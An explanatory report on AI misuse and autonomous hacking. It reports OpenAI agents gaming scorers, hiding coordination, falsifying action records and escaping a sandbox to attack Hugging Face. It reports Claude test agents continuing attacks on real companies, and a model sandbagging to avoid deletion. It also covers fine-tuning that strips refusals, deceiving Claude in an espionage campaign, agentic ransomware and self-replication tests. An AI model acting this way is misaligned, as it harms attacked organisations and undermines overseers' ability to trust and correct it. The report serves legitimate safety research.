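CAISI measured only what people can get from GLM-5.2 by writing requests, and describes its results as a lower bound on misuse. A person who has the weights can also tamper with the model, meaning change the model itself. Tampering can remove refusals while only slightly reducing the model's other abilities.

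*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. For every model, including the five with extra defences against tampering, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74.

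The limit on lost knowledge matters because tampering can also damage a model. Without the limit, some models scored high on harmfulness but might have been too weak to give practical help. Even with the limit, the score measures answers to questions, so it does not show that a tampered model can carry out a long attack.

Many would-be attackers do not need to tamper with a model themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled. They conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the effort required. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but when other researchers test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred.

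### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If refusals won't last, a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what it could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

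Removing refusals was easy. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. This made no difference to its hacking scores, because the original model had never refused the test tasks. Extra training on hacking may have slightly improved its results on professional-level competition problems, but the change was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every version of the model and OpenAI's closed model o3 scored 0% unless the testers gave hints.

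Most of the model's hacking failures came from its general weaknesses as an agent. It managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. It had already had extensive training in general agent skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more hacking practice added little.

In biology, training improved the results substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at the tasks. The final version still did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, though it about matched o3 on average in a set of outside tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either area. "High" is the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase existing routes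 to severe harm.

This is much better evidence than a test of the published model alone, because it includes a serious attempt to make the model more dangerous. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full ability. Their training data were limited, and they used a simple harness, although earlier research had shown that more elaborate ones can help. They also did not give rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably understates how dangerous those models already were.

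OpenAI's decision also depended partly on how much gpt-oss added to what other open-weight models could already do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that if every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large increase.

The gpt-oss result is also specific to a model from 2025. Within a year, another open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed AISI's full 32-step range in one of ten runs. The ranges are not the same, but gpt-oss's score of zero is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026.

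### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added afterwards.

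The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, many of them harmless.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. This seriously limits filtering as a safeguard for agents, because an agent with a web browser can look up what its model never learned. A second defence, added after training, made supplied information harder to use, but no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information.

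The evidence from larger models is mixed. OpenAI filtered some of the most hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained on those datasets in full. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, but it does show that a developer can filter its training data with little effect.

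*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. That is encouraging, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion. Filtering at that scale is also harder to do well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering mistakes and damage to data quality as the main problems.

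According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier companies already do some basic data filtering. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole fields of science and poorly for very narrow topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

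The general skills that make an agent dangerous may be even harder to filter out. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss was weak at managing its time, using tools and sticking with a promising approach. Developers are trying hard to improve skills like these, so none is likely to remove the data that teach them.

### Getting more from the same model

Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and it can continue for years after release. People build better harnesses, which help a model keep track of its work and recover from errors. They can also give it more computing time or train it further. A test result from the day of release is therefore a lower bound on how well the model will eventually do on the same tasks.

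Published estimates of the effect vary widely.

| What changed | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's recommended instructions | GLM-5.2 | Maths scores 5–10% lower without them |
| Extra methods for hacking problems | gpt-oss | At most 4 percentage points |
| Different harness and more reasoning | Claude Opus 4 | From 57.6% to 64.8% on GAIA |
| Five times the token budget | GPT-5.3 Codex | Hacking time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours |

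The first figure comes from CAISI and the second from Wallace and colleagues. The third and fourth come from earlier sections, and second attempts at failed tasks may explain part of the fourth.

The last result is by far the largest. Hacking horizons had been doubling about every 5.7 months, so a rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours equals about ten months of progress. That is longer than most estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models. A tester who gives a model too small a budget could therefore make an error as large as that lag when estimating when a capability will arrive.

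A larger computing budget helps less when a model lacks a skill altogether, according to an essay by Epoch AI. For tasks a model can solve at all, giving it more computing time is often more efficient than training it further, but training can also enable it to solve tasks that it couldn't have solved with any amount of computing time.

Falling prices add to the effect, because people can afford longer runs. However, a new model may be released before anyone has put much effort into eliciting the old one's capabilities. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 on AISI's range within weeks. Elicitation after release will matter more if new open-weight models are released less often, or if an old model is still the best that runs on cheap hardware.

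None of the tests in the table measured the effect directly by following one model for a year or more after its release. This uncertainty matters most for open-weight developers. If someone finds a much better way to use a closed model, its developer can retest the model and tighten its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has to predict, before publishing it, how capable other people might make it over many years.

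### What cheap models do not supply

Making an agent cheaper to run doesn't improve its judgment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index were among those that fell short in its November test of real work. An attacker therefore cannot expect a small model to decide which target is worth pursuing or to stop when somebody notices the attack.

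Agents also need access to accounts, money and systems. Sun and colleagues gave their agents a phone, working accounts and a payment method that required no password. AISI's range starts with the attacker already inside the network. A criminal would have to arrange all this separately, and some of it, such as passing identity checks, has been difficult for agents.

An attacker can partly make up for a model's unreliability by paying for more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking competition problems. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching for flaws in software on its own computers. On a live system, each failure might alert the owner, so needing that many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden.

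Someone also has to find out which attempts worked. This is easy when a program either runs or crashes, but slow when a person must read through hundreds of results. As the price of each attempt falls, checking makes up more of the total cost.

Cheap models are therefore most useful for harms that involve many short tasks, where a single failure matters little. In a larger version of the phone test, which compared each agent's actions with recorded examples, almost every model had its highest completion rate on fraud tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model that fits on a gaming card completed 68% of them, more than any of the closed models.

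## What recorded attacks and incidents show

Most evidence so far comes from tests in which researchers supplied the targets and usually left out defenders. Attackers have also used agents against real organisations since at least 2025. In the best-documented criminal cases, people chose the targets and agents did much of the technical work. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing broke into real systems that nobody had told them to attack.

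### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations and steal information. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

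Human operators chose the targets, built the software that ran the agents, and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. The agents then looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through the networks, and sorted the stolen data. The operators approved the most important steps, such as starting a break-in or choosing which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

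Claude often overstated its results. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False reports are a bigger problem on long tasks, because an agent will not try to repair a failed step that it treats as successful.

Anthropic banned the group's accounts over the following ten days, which it could do because Claude is a closed model. By then, the group had apparently handed its access to some networks to other teams.

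Some security experts doubted Anthropic's account. Anthropic sells AI, and its report advises security teams to try using AI for defence. The report names no victims and gives no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own networks, so outsiders can check very little of it. An analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, discusses the scepticism but argues that the case raises a real problem regardless of the commercial narrative around it.

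The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated it, and it could see only what the group did through Claude, so the estimate probably leaves out work such as building the software. Anthropic also cites the speed of the operation, which reached several actions per second. That speed shows the attack was automated, but ordinary scanning software is just as fast.

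The campaign shows that an unreliable agent can still be useful to attackers. If "a handful" means four or five, about 15% of the attacks succeeded. A group with a 15% chance against each of 30 targets has a better than 99% chance of breaching at least one.

### Later cases involving Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that every kind of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, had begun to operate the way the 2025 campaign did. In most of the hacking operations it describes, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

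One Russian espionage group, which targeted more than 20 organisations, had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its software and rework the software when it was detected. Agents usually get little feedback on their stealth, but a security product gives a clear result, so an agent can work on evading it much as it debugs a program.

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. One suspected affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaching a software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another attacker ran AI for about three weeks using a stolen account key, so the price of the model was hardly an obstacle.

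### JADEPUFFER

Ransomware makes a victim's data unusable so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring it. In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first ransomware attack that a language model had run from start to finish. Sysdig's account, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), describes an agent that entered one server, searched it for passwords and other secrets, and then attacked a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and whole databases, and left a ransom note.

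Some early coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* that there was "no human at the keyboard". According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark then clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the credentials for the break-in and chosen the victim. In its original report, Sysdig had said the origin of the database credentials was unknown.

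There is good evidence that a model did the rest. Its code was full of comments explaining the reason for each action, which people rarely write in code they will use once. It ran more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short time. After one failed login, it produced a fix for the specific cause in 31 seconds. This is weaker evidence about how closely a person was directing the agent, because Clark and his colleagues could not see its instructions. They also do not know which model it used.

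The agent carried out the extortion poorly. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not recover the data even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from technical documentation, so the model may have copied it from its training data, in which case any payment would have gone to a stranger. However, the address is also a working wallet and may belong to the attacker. The agent wrote in its code that it had backed up the data, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

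These mistakes made it harder for the attacker to profit, but they also caused the victim to lose the data permanently. Destroying data therefore requires less ability than holding it to ransom, and an agent can do serious damage even if it fails at its operator's goal.

Other security companies were less impressed. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Aaron Walton, of the security firm Expel, thought a person was still directing the model and looked unskilled. Walton pointed to the missing decryption key and the lack of a Bitcoin address, although Sysdig's report includes an address. In *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026), Heath Renfrow, co-founder of the recovery firm Fenix24, said that defenders lose valuable time if an agent can do several hours of skilled work in minutes. But he also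 advised organisations against focusing only on whether an attacker uses AI, since the damage is the same. Sysdig, Expel and Fenix24 all sell security services, so none is entirely disinterested.

Sysdig later caught JADEPUFFER on the first server again. According to *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026), the agent now had software built to destroy trained AI models, which Sysdig estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to retrain. When its first method of delivering the software failed, the agent took six versions and less than five and a half minutes to find one that worked. Sysdig found no sign that the software could steal data.

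Sysdig's original report mentions text planted on that server for an intruder to find. This suggests the server was a decoy for observing attackers, although Sysdig does not say so. If it was, the second attack may have harmed nobody, and neither the agent nor its operator seems to have detected Sysdig's monitoring.

### The 3AM attack on schools

An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into the network of a group of schools in the UK and then reached other schools, in an attack investigated by the security company Bitdefender. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes the attack as a hybrid operation, in which some parts looked like a person typing and others looked like an agent reading each result and trying again.

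Much of the evidence comes from timing. Each of the nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. One would expect this pattern if a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. The attacker also made mistakes typical of a model, such as using a login method that did not match the product's documentation.

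Baciu cautions that Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it could not tell which model the attacker used or where the model ran. It also could not rule out that a person was copying text between a chatbot and the victim's network. Manual copying is harder to believe in the JADEPUFFER case, where steps were sometimes only 12 seconds apart.

Baciu sorts attacks by whether AI writes the malicious software, helps people build their tools, or carries out the intrusion itself. JADEPUFFER seems to belong in the last group, and 3AM only partly. Apart from the program that encrypted the data, the 3AM attacker relied on legitimate or publicly available tools, and none of the methods was new. In both attacks, the model applied known methods quickly and persistently, which is enough against poorly maintained systems.

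### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out why. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

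In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the attack began as an attempt to cheat. An agent that could not find a legitimate solution to its task set up an unauthorised message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on every task in the test. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by obvious cheating, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

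One agent found Hugging Face credentials and later worked out how to get files from the company's servers. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using the method, and about 700 joined the attack in all. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The attack was probably unnecessary for that purpose.

OpenAI supplied the models, the computing power and a task that called for hacking. The agents chose the target and found their own way in. They also shared what they learned, and some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. Sharing lets a group of unreliable agents do much more. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.9%, and the others could then copy it. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, so the real advantage would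 be smaller.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Weak monitoring probably explains more of this than skilled stealth does. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They falsified the record of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts, but the cases the investigators saw were simple tests that were easy to notice. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

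Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5%.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI defined what they could study. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that. Their remit also excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

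### Claude and other models in company tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, and the only other case as serious was a fourth incident it had already found in August.

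In all four cases, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's systems to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

| Model | What it did to real systems | When the systems looked real |
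|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company, and deleted records | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Mostly insisted that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped, late in the run |
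| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |

Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which shows that the agents could stay on a task for more than a day. These are hours of the agent's own work, so they are not comparable with METR's time horizons. In the first three incidents, Claude needed only basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

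The Mythos 5 run also shows an agent trying to obtain resources. The agent needed to open an account and tried to raise money for a phone number, but failed. It then found a free email service that let it open the account anyway. Agents have struggled with identity checks and payments in tests, but this one found a way around the obstacle.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September, it instead judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

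The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

These models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could get them to do. But they do show that a model with a legitimate task and no harmful goal can still attack the wrong target if it has enough hacking ability and too little caution.

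Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Comparing the cases

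The table lists the cases roughly from the least autonomous to the most.

| Case | Who chose the target | What people supplied | What agents did | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3AM, 2026 | Probably a person | Probably the choice of each task | Probably the retries and some longer sequences | Unknown |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People | Software, infrastructure and approval of key steps | 80 to 90% of tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | Claude |
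| Later Claude misuse, 2025–26 | People | Targets and review of stolen data | Most of the execution in most cases | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus |
| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | A person | Infrastructure and stolen credentials | Nearly everything after that | Unknown |
| Claude test incidents, 2026 | Claude, often by mistake | A hacking task and an open connection | The whole attack | Three named Claude models and an internal one |
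| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents | A different hacking task | The whole attack, including escape and coordination | Mainly an internal OpenAI prototype |

More autonomous agents did not cause more harm. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who directed their agents, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. The most serious damage Anthropic identified in its July review was access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Criminals know which data are valuable and how to make money from them, while the agents in the tests were looking for something else.

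Investigators identified the model used in an attack only when an AI company was examining its own systems. Sysdig and Bitdefender saw the attacks from the victim's side and could not identify the models. No open-weight model has been confirmed in these cases, but that is weak evidence that attackers avoid such models. An attack using an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine would look like JADEPUFFER or 3AM, where the model is unknown.

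The criminal cases also probably understate what frontier models can do, because Anthropic found no hacking operations that used its Fable or Mythos models. Several agents in the company tests, by contrast, ran on models at or near the frontier without their usual safeguards, so the tests show more capability than most attackers could have obtained at the time.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Sysdig and Bitdefender recognised the use of AI from signs such as chatty comments and regular timing, which a careful attacker could avoid leaving. Suppose agents carry out 80 clumsy attacks and 20 careful ones, and investigators recognise half of the clumsy attacks but only one in 20 of the careful ones. They will record 40 clumsy attacks and one careful one, so careful attacks will make up about 2% of the recorded cases but 20% of all the attacks.

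Other biases make agents look more capable than they usually are. Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical misuse. Security companies gain publicity from announcing a "first", and few reports describe agents that failed.

Incidents inside AI companies become public only when the companies look for them and decide to disclose them. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more across the major companies and wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

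## How far a demonstration is from a dangerous system

The recorded attacks are few and unrepresentative, so much of what researchers know about autonomous harmful agents comes from tests. These tests can wrongly make a model look dangerous if the researchers removed the hard parts of the task, or harmless if they did not get the model's best performance.

### Three questions about a test

Researchers judge a test partly by three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the test measures the ability it is meant to measure, content validity is whether it covers all of that ability, and external validity is whether its results hold outside the test.

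Suppose a hacking test asks a model to retrieve a hidden file from a simulated company. The test has poor construct validity if a model can pass by finding the answer in the scoring software instead of hacking the company. It has a gap in content validity if the company has only one computer, because it then doesn't test whether the model can move through a network. Its external validity is doubtful if nobody is watching for intruders, because a model that passes might still fail against a company with a security team.

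Cheating of this kind does happen. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. Its score on the test would have been very weak evidence of its hacking ability.

External validity is the hardest of the three to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between results in tests and behaviour in the real world. It cites a study of models given extra training to sound warm. These models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, such as agreeing with false beliefs, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

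### A review of 19 studies

Risto Uuk and colleagues applied the three questions to 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. By loss of control they mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. They looked for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to this, including autonomous replication, strategic deception and situational awareness (a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances).

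Three of the researchers independently rated each study on each kind of validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They called a study's finding "highly plausible" if most of its ratings were reasonable, "weakly plausible" if most were cautionary, and "speculative" if even one was insufficient. For evidence against a property, the labels were "highly implausible" and "weakly implausible".

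The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than how probable loss of control is. Six of the eight properties received the same label. No study had high external validity.

The review labeled autonomous replication "speculative", which is less negative than it sounds. The label rests on two studies, the second Fudan study and RepliBench. Both had reasonable construct validity and cautionary ratings on the other two questions. One counted as evidence for replication and the other as evidence against, and the review treats an even split as speculative. However, the studies tested different skills, so both can be right. With more generous ratings, the label would have been "weakly plausible".

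The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025. Its most confident rating for any single study was "highly implausible", for a well-designed study that found little situational awareness. Models released since then often recognise when they are being tested, as described below. Uuk and colleagues warn that a model may seem self-aware because it has memorised a public benchmark. But if a model behaves differently once it recognises a test, the result is unreliable whether the recognition comes from self-awareness or memorisation.

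The most realistic test of replication would be to release a self-copying agent onto the internet, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues therefore suggest that studies of the most dangerous properties may never achieve high external validity. If so, a government that waits for such evidence will get it only from a real incident.

### The limits of the Palisade test

Palisade's replication test came too late for the review, but the same questions apply to it. Its construct validity looks good because a run counted as a success only if the copied model answered requests. An agent could not pass by starting a dummy program, the way some of the Fudan agents did.

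The demonstration tested only some of the abilities a dangerous system would need. The agents had to break in, copy a model and start it, but they did not have to find a target or keep the copy running against opposition.

External validity is the weakest of the three. The flaws were of types regularly found in real software, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists several ways the test conditions differed from real-world ones.

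| Condition in the test | Outside the test | Likely effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Each target had one simple flaw, and breaking in exposed login details for the machine | Applications rarely expose these details, so an attacker usually needs more steps | Lower |
| No active defences | Software that blocks or detects intruders | Lower |
| The instructions named the target | The agent has to find one | Lower |
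| Every target had suitable chips and enough storage | Few servers on the internet do | Lower |
| General-purpose harnesses and no special training | Someone could improve the harness or train the model for the task | Higher |

Most of these differences made the test easier than reality, but the last one means the success rates are not an upper limit on what the same models could do.

### Why one in a thousand is not a forecast

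Palisade tested one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, on three successive steps, each an attempt to copy the model to a new target. After a copy worked, the researchers saved the state of its machine and launched the next attack from there. Leaving out refusals, the model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each step is tried only once, the chance of completing all three is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about 0.1%.

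This figure depends heavily on its assumptions, as the table shows. Each row assumes that the steps are independent.

| Assumption | Chance of completing all three steps |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, one attempt at each step | 0.1% |
| The same, counting refusals as failures | 0.009% |
| A model that succeeds 33% of the time at each step | 4% |
| A model that succeeds 81% of the time at each step | 53% |
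| Qwen3.5-122B, up to ten attempts at each step | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with each success rate cut to a tenth | 0.0001% |

The 33% is the rate for Qwen3.6-27B on the first target. The same model completed a three-step chain without human help, using machines on three continents. Palisade gives no success rate for the chain, so the result shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

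The 81% rate is for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that cannot copy itself. Palisade included closed models to estimate an upper bound on what open-weight models would achieve as they approached the frontier. One open-weight model, GLM-5.2, has since matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but it has about 700 billion parameters and would need a much larger machine for each copy.

Repeated attempts make the largest difference for a given model. Ten attempts at each step raise the chance of completing every step from 0.1% to 25%, provided that nobody notices the failures and the model does not keep failing in the same way. Real defences lower the chance, and if they cut the success rate of each step by 90%, the chance of completing every step in a single pass falls to one in a million.

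Whether an agent would spread depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone removes it, and a chain of three doesn't measure that either. At a 6% success rate, a copy averages about 17 attempts per new copy. If every attempt took 30 to 60 minutes, as the successful ones did, that would take less than a day. But the copy would also need enough targets as easy as Palisade's, and nobody knows how many exist.

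### What a failed test can show

Component tests such as RepliBench are better at ruling out a danger than at proving one. The AI Security Institute designed RepliBench to support inability arguments, which hold only if every route to the harm requires the skill the model lacks.

An agent that passes a separate test of each part of a task can still fail at the whole task, because it can fail between the parts. In the first step of the Palisade test, Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 runs, but it started the second agent needed to do the copying in only 15 of them. Separate tests of hacking and copying would have missed this problem.

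Earning money is another example. In RepliBench, models sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. In a podcast episode about METR's research, Wiblin (2026) describes a more realistic test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It earned nothing in all four runs. An agent with no income could not pay rent of even $1 an hour for long.

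A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill if a model with the skill might fail anyway. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack a necessary skill, and a model with the skill would fail the test 10% of the time. A failure then lowers the chance that the model has the skill from 50% to 9%. But if the testers use a poor harness or too small a budget, a model with the skill might fail half the time. A failure would then lower the chance only to 33%, which is too high for testers to rely on the result if the harm is severe.

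An inability argument can also fail when there is another way to cause the same harm. In RepliBench, models could not pass identity checks, and they struggled to steal weights protected by realistic security. The open-weight models in the Palisade test did not need to do either. They broke into a machine instead of renting one, and their weights were available for anyone to download. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this.

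The argument is therefore strongest when it concerns a skill that an agent can't easily do without. One such skill is surviving a determined effort to shut it down, at least for an agent that is supposed to last. An agent can avoid needing to pass an identity check by stealing what it can't buy.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also fail a test on purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

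A model can do this selectively only if it can tell which situations are tests, and models are getting better at that. IAPS reports that, in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on a model to mention its suspicions would therefore miss most cases.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. The 43% and the 80% measure different things, so they do not conflict.

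cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test 43% of the time, testers will see it misbehave in 5.7% of cases. If it suspects one 80% of the time, they will see it misbehave in only 2%, a fifth of the rate they should worry about.

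Recognising a test cannot give a model an ability it lacks, so a genuine success in a test of ability still counts. But a failure or a record of good behaviour is less reassuring if the model may have recognised the test. This is a particular problem for inability arguments, which depend on failures.

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real situations as tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

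Monitoring models while they work is an alternative to relying on tests, but it may be getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Two opposite mistakes

A weak recent demonstration is a poor reason to dismiss a trend. Claude Opus 4's 6% success rate in the Palisade test might have made replication seem a distant concern, yet Opus 4.6 came out only nine months later. Uuk and colleagues similarly describe their own verdict as a baseline for monitoring, not a ceiling on the risk.

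A staged success also does not establish that a working threat exists. The title of the first Fudan paper, from 2024, claimed that AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line", but the paper's agents had only copied themselves on a computer that the researchers provided. Almost two years later, Anthropic said it had not yet found any replicator running out of control.

Uuk and colleagues cite critics who compare research on AI deception to 1970s studies that tried to teach language to apes. These critics think AI researchers may be reading human-like strategy into behaviour that has a simpler explanation. The criticism matters most for claims about what agents want, which are much harder to check than whether a copy of a model answers requests.

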